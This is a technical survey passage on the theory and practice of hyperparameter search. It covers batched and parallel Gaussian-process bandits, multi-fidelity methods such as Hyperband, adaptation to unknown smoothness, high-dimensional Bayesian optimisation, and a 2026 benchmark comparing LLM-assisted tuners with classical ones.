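A laboratory with many machines can run a batch of trials at once, but must choose all of them before seeing any of their scores. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, showed that this restriction increases regret very little. Their batched elimination method makes the size of each batch the geometric mean of T, the total number of trials, and the previous batch size, which is taken as 1 for the first batch. For T = 1,000 this gives four batches, of 32, 179, 424 and the remaining 365 trials, and a million trials need only five batches.

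Each batch can be much longer than the last because the searcher has already discarded the worst configurations. After a batch of N trials, the remaining configurations fall short of the best by at most order √(γ_T/N), up to logarithms. If the next batch has √(TN) trials, its total regret is √(TN) × √(γ_T/N), or √(Tγ_T). Every batch contributes regret of the same order, so about log log T batches are enough to match the best sequential methods up to logarithms.

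If each trial takes a day, a sequential search with 1,000 trials takes almost three years. With 424 machines, the four-round search takes four days. It still uses 1,000 training runs, though, and the lower bound on the number of runs applies in full, because a sequential searcher can do anything that a searcher who sees scores late can do.

For a fixed number of rounds J there is a stronger lower bound. With a Matérn kernel, cumulative regret is at least of order

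T^((1−η)/(1−η^J)), where η = ν/(2ν + d).

The exponents for ν = 5/2 are:

| Rounds J | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.753 | 0.869 |
| no limit | 0.64 | 0.750 | 0.868 |

The proof relies on a batch that starts too early and lasts too long. The searcher chooses every point in that batch using only earlier scores, so a peak too low to show up in those scores stays hidden until the batch ends. Li and Scarlett assumed that the searcher fixes all batch sizes in advance. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, removed this assumption by constructing a separate family of hard functions for each round. They showed that choosing batch sizes during the search gives essentially no advantage. They also showed that near-optimal regret needs log log T divided by log(1/η) rounds, and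 this count is accurate to the leading constant.

The number of rounds is smaller when d is large relative to ν. A harder search needs larger batches to learn anything, which leaves fewer rounds.

In tuning, where only the final configuration matters, a single round can reach the best worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. Always trying the most uncertain configuration achieves this rate without using the scores, so all the trials can be chosen in advance. Adaptive choices may still help a great deal on an ordinary loss surface. In Li and Scarlett's experiments on two synthetic functions, fewer rounds tended to give more regret, and the fully sequential GP-UCB had the least regret with well-chosen settings.

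### Workers that don't wait for each other

Training runs rarely all finish at the same time, so many laboratories start a new trial whenever a machine becomes free. If Q other trials are still running, the searcher chooses the next one without their scores. Takeno and Iwazaki analysed Thompson sampling in this setting in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (August 2026). Thompson sampling chooses trials using random draws, which spread out the pending trials.

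Earlier guarantees multiplied the entire regret by a power of Q. For ν = 5/2 and 2 inputs, this factor is about 5 when Q = 100. Takeno and Iwazaki replaced it with a separate term, so that the bound is of order

Q^1.4 + T^0.79,

apart from logarithms. Ignoring constants, the second term is the larger one after about 3,700 trials when Q = 100, and from then on the delay hardly affects the guarantee. The proof shows that only a limited number of trials can have a much larger uncertainty because of the missing scores.

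Some regret of order Q is unavoidable, since the first Q choices are made before any results are available. It is not known whether the power 1.4 is necessary. Without noise, a factor of Q^(ν/d) still multiplies the main term when d exceeds ν. In the paper's simulations with three inputs, the delay mattered less than this bound suggests.

### Short runs and Hyperband

A searcher can also make individual trials cheaper by training for fewer steps, on less data or with a smaller model. A multi-fidelity search combines such approximations with full runs. Successive halving, a common form of it, trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best of them and trains those for longer. Suppose that a full run takes 81 units of computing and that a third of the configurations survive each stage:

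| Configurations | Units for each | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search considers 81 configurations and uses 405 units, as many as five full runs. If the surviving configurations continue from their last checkpoint instead of starting again, the search uses 297 units.

The weakness is the first stage, which discards two thirds of the configurations after 1/81 of a full run. Hyperband, which Li, Jamieson and colleagues introduced in 2016, guards against this by using several schedules with different starting lengths. This example has five schedules, each using roughly the same amount of compute. One is the schedule in the table, and another gives five random configurations a full run each. Even if short runs are useless, about a fifth of the budget goes to ordinary random search, so Hyperband needs at most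 about five times the budget of random search to do as well.

### How bias limits the saving

To see how much cheap runs could save in the worst case, suppose that one costs a fraction c of a full run and has the same noise, and that its expected score differs from f(x) by at most ζ. This allows the cheap runs to show a hidden peak of height 2ε with a height of only 2ε − ζ. The information from a trial is proportional to the squared height, so a cheap run on the peak provides a fraction (1 − ζ/2ε)² of the information from a full run. The lower bound on the total cost then falls by a factor of at most

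(1/c) (1 − ζ/2ε)²,

and doesn't fall at all if this is below 1. For c = 1/27 and ε = 0.002:

| Bias ζ | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 times |
| 0.001 | 15 times |
| 0.002 | 7 times |
| 0.003 | 1.7 times |
| 0.004 or more | none |

Once the bias reaches 2ε, the surface measured by approximate runs can be completely flat, and the bound for full runs applies again in full. Approximate runs of a fixed length therefore help early in a search, when it is still coarse, but stop helping as the target error shrinks. Even unbiased approximate runs only divide the required compute by a constant and leave the exponent 2 + d/ν unchanged.

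Training for longer reduces the bias but uses more compute per trial. If halving the bias takes twice as much training, the compute needed for a useful trial grows as 1/ε, and the exponent for total compute rises to 3 + d/ν until the trials are as long as full runs. In 2020, Fiegel, Gabillon and Valko proved lower bounds that depend in this way on how quickly bias falls as compute per trial increases.

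On easier surfaces, cheap runs can save much more than the constant 1/c. The searcher can safely discard any configuration whose expected cheap score is more than 2ζ below the best such score. If 1% of the space remains, the full runs need to cover only that 1%. Kandasamy and colleagues extended GP-UCB along these lines in 2016. On a flat surface with one low peak, the searcher can't discard anything this way.

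In language-model training, the bias of short runs is partly systematic. Ajroldi and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate together and found that the best batch size grows roughly as the 0.46th power of the number of training tokens. An engineer who tunes on 6 billion tokens will therefore choose a batch about a quarter of the best size for 120 billion. A formula fitted to such a trend can correct for part of the bias, as it can when engineers transfer settings from small models to large ones.

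Stopping a run early introduces a further bias when the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Ajroldi and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for the first 80% of the tokens, apart from a short warm-up, and then reduced it. The reduction lowered the loss in every setting they describe, but generally by more for high learning rates and small batches. A search that compares runs before this final phase will tend to underrate those configurations, and may discard one that would have ended with the lowest loss. Skipping the phase would still save a lot of computing, because these final reductions took about 79% of the computing in their study.

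## Unknown smoothness and simpler structure

The bounds so far assume that the searcher knows the kernel and that the objective may be the worst function the kernel allows. In ordinary tuning nobody knows the kernel. The lower bounds still hold, but the methods that matched them may no longer do so. The objective may also be much easier than the worst case, because it depends on only a few inputs or its peak stands out from the rest of the surface.

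### A spike where a good searcher would not look

Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that no method can achieve the best possible cumulative regret on both smooth and rough functions unless it is given the type of function in advance. They measure smoothness by an exponent α, where a configuration at distance r from the optimum falls short of the best value by at most order r^α. A second exponent, β, describes how rare good configurations are. Those within Δ of the best value fill at most a fraction of order Δ^β of the box.

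With one input and β = 1, the best possible cumulative regret is of order √T for α = 1 and T^(2/3) for α = 1/2. Any method that achieves order √T regret on the smoother functions has regret of at least order T^(3/4) on some rougher function.

*On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* (Locatelli, 2021) gives the full proof, which again relies on a hidden peak, but in a region that a good searcher has reason to avoid. Suppose that the noise level is 1 and the searcher has 10,000 trials. The smooth objective has one broad peak and, in ten cells elsewhere, a plateau 0.05 lower. The rough objective adds a narrow spike in one of those ten cells, rising 0.1 above the plateau and therefore 0.05 above the broad peak.

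A method whose regret on the smooth objective is at most 100, or √T, can run at most 2,000 trials on the plateau, because each one adds 0.05 to the regret. At least one cell therefore gets 200 trials or fewer. Even if all 200 land on the top of the spike, the KL divergence is at most 200 × 0.1²/2 = 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the spike can change the probability of anything the method does by at most 0.71. So there is an appreciable chance that the method fails to detect a spike in that cell, in which case its regret is at least 0.05 on nearly every trial.

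The constant in the theorem is about 0.008, so the result is useful for understanding how regret grows with the number of trials, but not for estimating the regret of a particular search. With a hundred times as many trials, the regret bound on the rough objective grows by a factor of 32, compared with 22 for a method designed for rough functions.

The argument works only because the two objectives have different best values. A searcher who knew the best value would know whether the broad peak was good enough. Locatelli and Carpentier show that adapting to unknown smoothness then increases regret only by logarithmic factors. In tuning, the lowest achievable loss is normally unknown.

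### How large the cost is

Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, worked out the best compromises for one input without the condition on β. Each compromise has a parameter m between 1/2 and 1, and its regret grows with the exponent

max(m, 1 − mα/(α + 1)).

Choosing m amounts to choosing the smoothness at which the method will be optimal. The table gives the exponents for two choices:

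| True smoothness α | α known | Optimal at α = 1 (m = 2/3) | Optimal for very smooth functions (m = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Hadiji's method achieves any of these compromises, up to logarithmic factors, by moving from fine grids to coarser ones. The first phase is short and uses a fine grid. Each later phase lasts twice as long as the one before and uses a grid half as fine. For each earlier phase, the method can also choose to repeat a configuration drawn at random from that phase's trials. A narrow peak found early therefore stays available after the grid has become too coarse to contain it.

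*Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* extends the impossibility result to kernels. For Matérn kernels and one input, the exponents follow the same formula with ν in place of α. A method that is optimal for ν = 5/2 has regret of at least order T^0.81 on some function with ν = 1/2, compared with T^0.75 for a method given the correct ν. Ignoring constants, the first is about 1.5 times the second after 1,000 trials. An existing algorithm, CORRAL, matches the bound for some pairs of ν values by running several searches with different assumed values and gradually using the better ones more often. The proof covers only one input, though according to the paper it should extend to more.

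Overestimating smoothness without adaptation is riskier. If the true function is rougher than ν = 5/2 implies, a standard method set to that value has no guarantee that its average regret will fall at all.

Adaptation becomes possible again for self-similar functions, which loosely means functions that are about equally rough at every scale. An algorithm can then use coarse data to estimate how rough the function is at scales too fine to explore. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) uses this condition for problems in which the best choice depends on circumstances, and *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) uses it for objectives that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The plateau with one spike violates the condition because data from the rest of the plateau contain no sign of the spike.

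### Why tuning mostly escapes this cost

When only the final configuration matters, not knowing the smoothness adds almost nothing to the regret. A trial on the plateau uses up part of the budget but does no other harm, so the searcher can divide the budget among searches that assume different degrees of smoothness and then compare their recommendations. Locatelli proves that this achieves the best possible simple regret for every α and β, up to logarithmic factors. Searches with the wrong α waste their share of the trials, but a logarithmically fine grid of values contains one close enough to the true α.

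The searcher still can't tell how close the result is to the best possible one. Locatelli notes that a reliable error bar that shrinks at the right speed for every degree of smoothness generally does not exist. An engineer may therefore have found a configuration within 0.001 of the best loss and have no valid way to conclude from the data that further search is pointless.

A wrong length-scale does less damage than a wrong ν, because it changes the constants in the bound but not the exponents. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) handles it with a version of GP-UCB that keeps a list of candidate length-scales. Each round, the method uses the candidate with the lowest theoretical regret, given how often the search has already used it. Regret bounds grow faster for short length-scales, so the method uses them less often.

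### A kernel that is slightly wrong

The true objective may lie outside the assumed RKHS. Suppose it differs arbitrarily from some function in the RKHS, by at most ζ at every configuration. Bogunovic and Krause proved in 2021 that cumulative regret of order ζT is then unavoidable, because no method can resolve the arbitrary part. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of √γ_T, where γ_T is the maximum information gain.

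*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes that factor, up to logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, 5 inputs and 10,000 trials, γ_T is of order 100. Ignoring constants, an error of ζ = 0.001 could add 0.01 to the regret per trial under the earlier guarantee but only 0.001 under the new one. The method splits the box into regions and fits a separate model in each, so an error in one region does not distort the predictions in another. The proof assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded and that its eigenvalues fall fast enough within each region.

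A slightly wrong kernel therefore does little harm as long as the target ε is well above ζ. Practical methods may be less robust than these specially designed ones. According to *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026), earlier work suggests that algorithms with optimal regret under the right prior can do poorly even when the prior is only mildly wrong.

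### The fractal edge of trainability

Neural-network training can break down abruptly when a setting such as the learning rate is too high. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps where this happens for very small networks. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), each network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the number of training examples equalled the number of parameters, 272. Sohl-Dickstein trained a network at every point of a grid of two settings, such as the learning rates of the two layers. A run counted as converged if the average of its last 20 losses was below its starting loss.

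The boundary between converged and diverged runs was fractal in every configuration tested, with new detail appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude of magnification. Its fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a curve that fills an area has dimension 2. The tests included two activation functions, a deep linear network, training on small batches and a dataset with a single example.

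Later work suggests that the cause is simple non-convexity. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity (2024)* adds a cosine ripple to a simple loss function, and the boundary becomes fractal once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* reports similar boundaries for decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

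Mapping the boundary would take many evaluations. Halving the grid spacing leaves half of the uncertain area around a smooth boundary, but about 73% around a boundary of dimension 1.55. If the score jumps at the boundary, the objective over the whole box has an infinite Matérn norm, because every function in a Matérn RKHS is continuous. The guarantees for GP methods then do not cover a box that includes the boundary.

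The fractal boundary depends only on whether runs converge, so it doesn't measure smoothness inside the trainable region. The loss surface could be perfectly flat on one side of the edge. Sohl-Dickstein does cite earlier evidence that the final loss depends chaotically on the settings. For a fixed seed, such variation would be hard to distinguish from seed noise, since a tiny change in the learning rate would alter the result much as a new seed does. The objective f averages over seeds, so this variation probably adds more to σ than to the roughness of f. The fractal edge matters more to a search if the best configurations lie right beside it.

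### When only a few inputs matter

Suppose that only s of the d inputs affect the objective. A searcher who knows which ones they are can fix the others at any value, and the lower bound for the Matérn kernel becomes

T = Ω( (σ²/ε²) (B/ε)^(s/ν) ).

If the searcher knows s but not which inputs are relevant, it can run a separate search for each possible set of s inputs and compare the best configurations found. One of these searches varies the right inputs and finds a good configuration. This multiplies the number of trials by roughly the number of possible sets, which can be large but does not depend on ε, so the exponent is still 2 + s/ν. More efficient methods can reuse trials across sets.

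For 14 inputs and ν = 5/2:

| Relevant inputs s | Possible sets | Cost of halving ε | Cost of cutting ε tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 7 | 630 |
| 3 | 364 | 9 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 2,002 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 1 | 194 | 40 million |

Random search benefits when only a few inputs matter, even if we don't know which ones. If 3 of 14 inputs are relevant, 300 random trials cover those three about as densely as a grid with 6.7 values per axis, compared with 1.5 if all 14 matter.

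Real inputs seldom have exactly zero effect, and how unequal their effects are has to be measured. If the minor inputs together change the objective by at most ζ, ignoring them has the same consequence as using a kernel that is wrong by ζ. While ε is well above ζ, the search behaves like one over s inputs. As ε shrinks, inputs that could be ignored become relevant, and each raises the exponent by 1/ν.

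### Sums of small parts

An objective can depend on every input and still be easy to search if the inputs don't all interact. Suppose f is a sum of m functions, each depending on its own group of s inputs. The natural kernel is then the sum of m kernels, one for each group.

The general theorem of Ma and Scarlett gives the rate, because it requires no particular form of kernel. For positive semidefinite matrices K₁ and K₂,

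log det(I + K₁ + K₂) ≤ log det(I + K₁) + log det(I + K₂),

so the information gain of the sum is at most the total for its parts. It is also at least that of any single part. For Matérn parts, γ_T is therefore between one and m times order T^(s/(2ν+s)). The best cumulative regret, of order √(Tγ_T) up to logarithms, grows as T^((ν+s)/(2ν+s)). Only the size of the groups enters the exponent, while the number of groups contributes at most a factor of √m.

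With ν = 5/2, 14 inputs in seven separate pairs give an exponent of 0.64, compared with 0.87 without this structure. The constant factor can still be large. One simple strategy, tuning the seven pairs one after another to within ε/7 each, takes about 7 × 7^2.8, or 1,600, times as many trials as tuning a single pair to within ε. But at B/ε = 500 the count (B/ε)^(d/ν) is 144 for one pair and 1.3 quadrillion for 14 inputs, so tuning the pairs separately still takes far fewer trials.

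The risk is choosing the wrong groups. Ajroldi and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate together because the best value of one depends on the other. A model that put the two in separate groups could not represent that dependence, so their interaction would become part of ζ.

### Longer length-scales in high dimensions

Practitioners call this kind of search Bayesian optimization and long regarded it as unsuitable for problems with many inputs. Much of the difficulty came from the length-scale. The squared distance between two random points in the box [0, 1]^d averages d/6. With an SE kernel and a length-scale of 0.5, the kernel value at that distance is 0.51 for 2 inputs, 0.0013 for 20 and about 10^(−29) for 200. With many inputs, the GP therefore treats almost every untried configuration as unrelated to all the trials, so its predictions hardly depend on the scores.

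In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) changed the length-scale prior so that typical values grow with the square root of the dimension. Distances in the box grow at the same rate, so the kernel value in the example stays at 0.51 for any number of inputs. With this one change, the standard method clearly outperformed specialized algorithms on several real-world problems, some with hundreds of inputs. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the specialized algorithms had worked for much the same reason, since their structural assumptions also make the model simpler.

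The lower bound still applies with the longer length-scale, but to a narrower class of functions, in which fewer peaks can hide. In the earlier example with ν = 5/2, 14 inputs and B/ε = 500, the narrowest Gaussian-shaped bump has a width of 0.16ℓ. The box has room for 78 billion whole bumps at ℓ = 1 but only one at ℓ = √14, about 3.7, so counting the possible bump locations gives no useful bound at that target.

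Researchers disagree about why the method works so well. Part of the earlier failure may have been numerical. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that if the software starts fitting from a short length-scale, the gradient used to adjust it can vanish. This happens when all kernel values are practically zero, because a slightly longer length-scale then makes practically no difference, and the fit stays where it started.

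*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes the preference for smoothness to its limit. Length-scales that grow faster than √d would eventually allow only constant functions, so the paper uses a modified linear kernel, the smoothest choice that still allows the objective to vary. It argues that linear models can be competitive after a correction for the geometry of the problem. Without this correction, a linear function on a box is always highest at a corner. A linear function of d inputs has about d coefficients, and T trials determine each only to within about σ/√T. These errors add up across the inputs, so the search needs on the order of σ²d²/ε² trials. This is far fewer than the Matérn bound requires, but few engineers would believe that their loss surface is linear.

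*BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for high-dimensional methods, calls the plain method's success particularly striking because the algorithm is almost the same as the one from the 1970s. The method may succeed because real objectives are as smooth as the long length-scales imply. Alternatively, with a few hundred trials in a space with hundreds of inputs, any model that finds a consistent direction of improvement may score well, even if the search ends far from the optimum. When the optimum is unknown, the regret is too, so comparing the best scores found cannot distinguish these explanations.

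### A lower bound for each function

A minimax bound describes only the hardest function in the class. *Instance-Dependent Regret Analysis of Kernelized Bandits* (Shekhar and Javidi, 2022) derives a lower bound on cumulative regret for each individual function. The bound covers only methods whose regret on every function in the class stays below some power of T with an exponent less than 1. This restriction is necessary because a method can do well on one function by luck, for example by always trying the same configuration.

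Such a method must rule out that the true objective is f plus a bump somewhere else. At a configuration with a shortfall of u, the bump must be higher than u to create a new optimum, so its width must be at least of order u^(1/ν). Ruling it out takes on the order of σ²/u² trials, each adding u to the regret, for a total of order σ²/u. The lower bound comes from summing this regret over all the separate bumps that fit into the box, down to a smallest shortfall that depends on T.

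Flat functions are the hardest because the whole box is nearly optimal and bumps of the smallest height fit everywhere. If the objective instead falls with the square of the distance from its peak, configurations within u of the peak value fill only a share of order u^(d/2) of the box, and few low bumps fit there. For example, with ν = 3/2 and 2 inputs, the best worst-case regret rate is T^0.7. For a method that achieves this rate, counting the bumps gives a regret lower bound of order T^0.4 on a function with such a quadratic peak.

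Shekhar and Javidi also constructed a method that matches the worst-case rate up to logarithms and does better on easy functions. By the same count, its regret bound here is about T^0.6. For a finite set of configurations with success-or-failure scores, regret might grow as slowly as log T, but *Open Problem* (2024) left this unsettled.

For simple regret, Locatelli's exponents α and β give a more complete answer. The best possible rate is

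T^(−α/(2α + d − αβ)).

A quadratic peak has α = 2 and β = d/2, so αβ = d and the rate is T^(−1/2) for any number of inputs. The number of trials then grows as 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes four times as many trials.

### Random functions in one dimension

A random draw from a smooth Gaussian process also usually has a quadratic peak. Scarlett (2018), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension*, proved that the best cumulative regret for such draws is between order √T and order √(T log T). The result holds for one-dimensional inputs, with the SE kernel or a Matérn kernel with ν above 2.

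The upper bound uses a method that works in stages, halving its target error η each time. In every stage it repeats trials at a few points until it knows their values to within η, then discards the regions that cannot contain the optimum. A random function almost always has a single highest peak, separated by some gap from the second-highest, so after a fixed number of stages only the neighbourhood of that peak remains. This neighbourhood has width of order √η and slope at most of order √η, so a fixed number of points covers it to within η. Each stage then needs about σ²/η² trials, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each trial falls short of the optimum by about η. The last stage contributes most of the regret, so the total is about σ√T.

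Scarlett's lower bound holds even when the searcher knows roughly where the peak is. The proof draws a random function on a slightly wider interval and shifts it left or right by a small distance δ, each with probability 1/2. The searcher is given the original function and only has to find the direction of the shift. Near the peak, the two versions differ by only about δ², so telling them apart takes about σ²/δ⁴ trials. If δ is about (σ²/T)^(1/4), the searcher cannot reliably identify the direction within T trials and loses about δ² per trial, or σ√T in total.

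For one input, the difference from the worst case is modest. With ν = 3, the worst-case exponent is 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a random function. Scarlett expects similar rates for any fixed number of inputs, and with many inputs the difference would be much larger. The method is impractical, as Scarlett says, because its constants are large and it requires knowing properties such as the gap between the two highest peaks.

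*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proved that ordinary GP-UCB achieves nearly √T regret on random functions of several inputs without this information. Its trials soon concentrate around the peak, so they provide much less information about the whole function than γ_T allows. The standard guarantee is too pessimistic because it uses γ_T.

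The theorem covers the SE kernel and Matérn kernels for which 2ν + d ≤ ν², where d is the number of inputs. ν must therefore be at least about 2.7 with 2 inputs and about 4.9 with 14. The popular choice ν = 5/2 satisfies this condition only with one input.

### Finding the right hill

In these results, the exponent no longer depends on the number of inputs, d, but the constants still do. Scarlett notes that the upper bound would depend exponentially on d, or worse. Iwazaki warns that if d grew even as slowly as log T, the hidden constants could make the regret grow faster than T.

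Much of this effort goes into finding the highest hill. Suppose the region where the surface is roughly quadratic spans a quarter of each axis. With 2 inputs, it fills one sixteenth of the box, and a few dozen random trials will almost certainly hit it. With 14 inputs, it fills about one part in 268 million, or one part in 16,384 if it spans half of each axis. The searcher can get there sooner only if the surface slopes towards the hill from far away, as Hvarfner and colleagues assume when they use long length-scales.

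Improving a configuration that is already on the hill containing the optimum takes far fewer evaluations than the worst case. For 14 inputs and ν = 5/2, each halving of ε multiplies the number of evaluations by 4 instead of 194. The number of inputs d still matters, since a quadratic function of 14 inputs has 120 coefficients, but the number of coefficients grows only as d². An engineer who starts from a configuration that worked well for a similar model may already be on that hill, and in that case avoids most of the evaluations that make the worst case exponential in d.

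## Hyperparameter search compared with the bounds

The hard functions in the lower-bound proofs are flat except for one narrow peak, and every input matters for locating it. Few measured tuning problems have this shape. Usually a small number of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) account for most of the variation in quality, and the loss surface often has a single broad basin.

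### How few hyperparameters matter

In 2012, Bergstra and Bengio fitted Gaussian processes to the results of many training runs and found that only a few hyperparameters mattered on most datasets. Which ones mattered varied by dataset, so an engineer could not drop the same ones from every search.

Most later studies measure importance with functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, which *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes. The analyst fits a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the configurations and their scores. The fitted surface is then split into a sum of parts, each depending on one hyperparameter or on one combination of them. The importance of a hyperparameter is its part's share of the total variance. *PED-ANOVA* (2023) illustrates the idea with the loss

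f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂²/10.

If both inputs have the same range, x₁ accounts for 99% of the variance and x₂ for 1%.

An input with a small share can still matter when the target is strict. Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1 and x₁ is at its best value. An engineer who accepts a shortfall of 0.1 can leave x₂ anywhere in its range, but one who accepts only 0.001 must bring x₂ within 0.1 of zero.

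The shares can also mislead because they describe the whole search space, including configurations that nobody would use. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) found very small importances for each hyperparameter on its own, because of a few outliers with very high errors that occurred only for certain combinations of values. Suppose 1% of configurations fail, with an error rate 0.8 above the others, and the rest have a standard deviation of 0.02. The failures then account for 94% of the variance, and the analysis gives almost no information about how to improve a good configuration. The paper recommends restricting the analysis to the best-performing configurations.

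Some hyperparameters also exist only when another hyperparameter has certain values. For example, momentum exists only for some optimizers. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) extends importance measures to such search spaces.

### The effective number of hyperparameters

Lourie and colleagues define the effective number of hyperparameters, d⋆, as the number of directions in which the loss surface curves near the optimum. If the surface there is quadratic, some directions may have no curvature, and moving along them does not change the loss. The share of random configurations whose loss is within u of the best is proportional to u^(d⋆/2), so random search with exact scores has a shortfall of order T^(−2/d⋆) after T trials.

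The table assumes the surface is quadratic throughout the search space. The last column gives the median shortfall as a share of the gap between the worst and best losses.

| Effective number d⋆ | Cost of halving the shortfall | Shortfall after 300 random trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the trials | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4 times | 5% |
| 6 | 8 times | 13% |
| 14 | 128 times | 42% |

Lourie and colleagues tested the theory with 1,024 training runs on each of three problems: a small language model with six hyperparameters, a fine-tuned text classifier with five and an image classifier with eight. In all three, the best scores followed the distribution expected from a quadratic surface with normal noise.

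The quadratic region was also large, containing 44%, 57% and 34% of the random configurations. If each region were a box, it would span about 87% to 89% of every axis. With 14 inputs, about one random trial in seven would land in a region spanning 87% of each axis, compared with one in 268 million for the earlier hill, which spans a quarter of each axis.

The search is easy partly because Lourie and colleagues used ranges typical of what practitioners might choose for a new model, and such ranges reflect years of earlier training runs. If the range of each of the six language-model hyperparameters were twice as wide and the quadratic region stayed the same, the region's share of the search space would fall from 44% to 0.7%.

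Knowing the shape of the loss surface also helps an engineer decide when to stop searching. Locatelli showed that reliable error bars generally don't exist for functions of unknown smoothness, but Lourie and colleagues can compute a confidence interval for the best achievable loss when the surface is quadratic and the noise is normal. Using 48 trials from each problem, they predicted how random search would progress with more trials, whereas confidence bands that didn't assume a quadratic surface became uninformative after eight trials.

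### One basin or many

In 2022, Pushak and Hoos found that the loss surfaces of automated machine-learning pipelines were often unimodal (having a single basin) or even convex. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports more mixed results. Neighbouring configurations mostly had similar losses, as a kernel assumes, and a considerable fraction of the surfaces had one basin. Others, especially those for decision trees, had from a handful to dozens of local optima. Many surfaces also had flat regions where neighbouring configurations scored practically the same.

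Noise can inflate such counts in flat regions. On a flat grid with two inputs, one point in five scores higher than all four of its neighbours by chance. Noise is a less likely explanation for the results of *ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark for tuning reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its landscapes are averaged over ten random seeds, and some still have several separate good regions.

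Even a single basin can be awkward to search if its long axis runs diagonally. In a small language model described by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, halving the batch size helped only when the search agent also lowered the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.027 and changed the point at which that rate began to fall. With the old values, the smaller batch would have done worse than the original configuration, so an engineer changing one setting at a time would have rejected it.

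No landscape study can rule out a narrow peak, and no search can reliably find one, because the peak fills so little of the space. With six inputs, a peak that spans a quarter of each axis fills one part in 4,096, and a study with 1,024 random runs would miss it 78% of the time. These studies do establish that the part of the surface they sampled is easy to search, which is what matters to an engineer who wants a good configuration and doesn't need a guarantee.

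### Nine methods and 14 hyperparameters

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared nine methods on a search of realistic size. The task came from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's program that lets a language model improve a training script. Each trial trained a language model of roughly 50 million parameters for five minutes on one GPU. The 14 hyperparameters included the depth of the network, the batch sizes, several learning rates and the pattern of attention windows, which sets how much of the preceding text each layer can use. Each method had 24 hours of training time, enough for 288 full trials, and ran with three seeds.

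Four of the methods don't use a language model:

- Random search draws every configuration independently.
- TPE estimates where good and bad trials lie, and proposes configurations that are likely among the good ones and unlikely among the bad.
- CMA-ES draws configurations from a normal distribution and moves its mean and covariance towards the better ones.
- SMAC predicts scores with a random forest.

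Two methods were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model inside a Bayesian search. In two others, a language model ran the whole search, either choosing values for the 14 hyperparameters or rewriting the training code freely. The ninth method, Centaur, runs CMA-ES but lets a language model override about 30% of its proposals. Centaur gives the language model CMA-ES's current mean, step size and covariance, along with the best and most recent trials.

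The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Random search reached 0.9873 and TPE 0.9768. With Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, the code-editing agent reached 0.9814 and Centaur 0.9763. The agent confined to the 14 hyperparameters did worse than random search, at 0.9904. A smaller Qwen model in the same role stayed close to its starting point, with a standard deviation across trials of only 3.7% of each hyperparameter's range. Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best result, 0.9739.

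Each of these figures is the best single score from a search, so it partly reflects luck. The figures are also close together, with Centaur's best result improving on random search by 1.4%. Progress had largely levelled off after about 300 trials.

### Running out of memory

Large models and large batches can exceed the GPU's memory, and the trial crashes without a score. Ferreira and colleagues found that avoiding such crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations. With the smaller Qwen model, the two versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory in 59% and 64% of their trials, and neither beat random search. Centaur ran out of memory in 13% to 20% of its trials, whichever language model it used. The code-editing agent's rate fell with better models, from 19% with the smaller Qwen to 12% with the larger one, 5% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

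The theory describes out-of-memory failures poorly because the objective jumps at the memory limit, as it can at the edge of trainability. In practice the jump does less harm than this suggests, because a run that crashes ends early and uses little of the budget, and an engineer can often predict the crash from the model and batch sizes.

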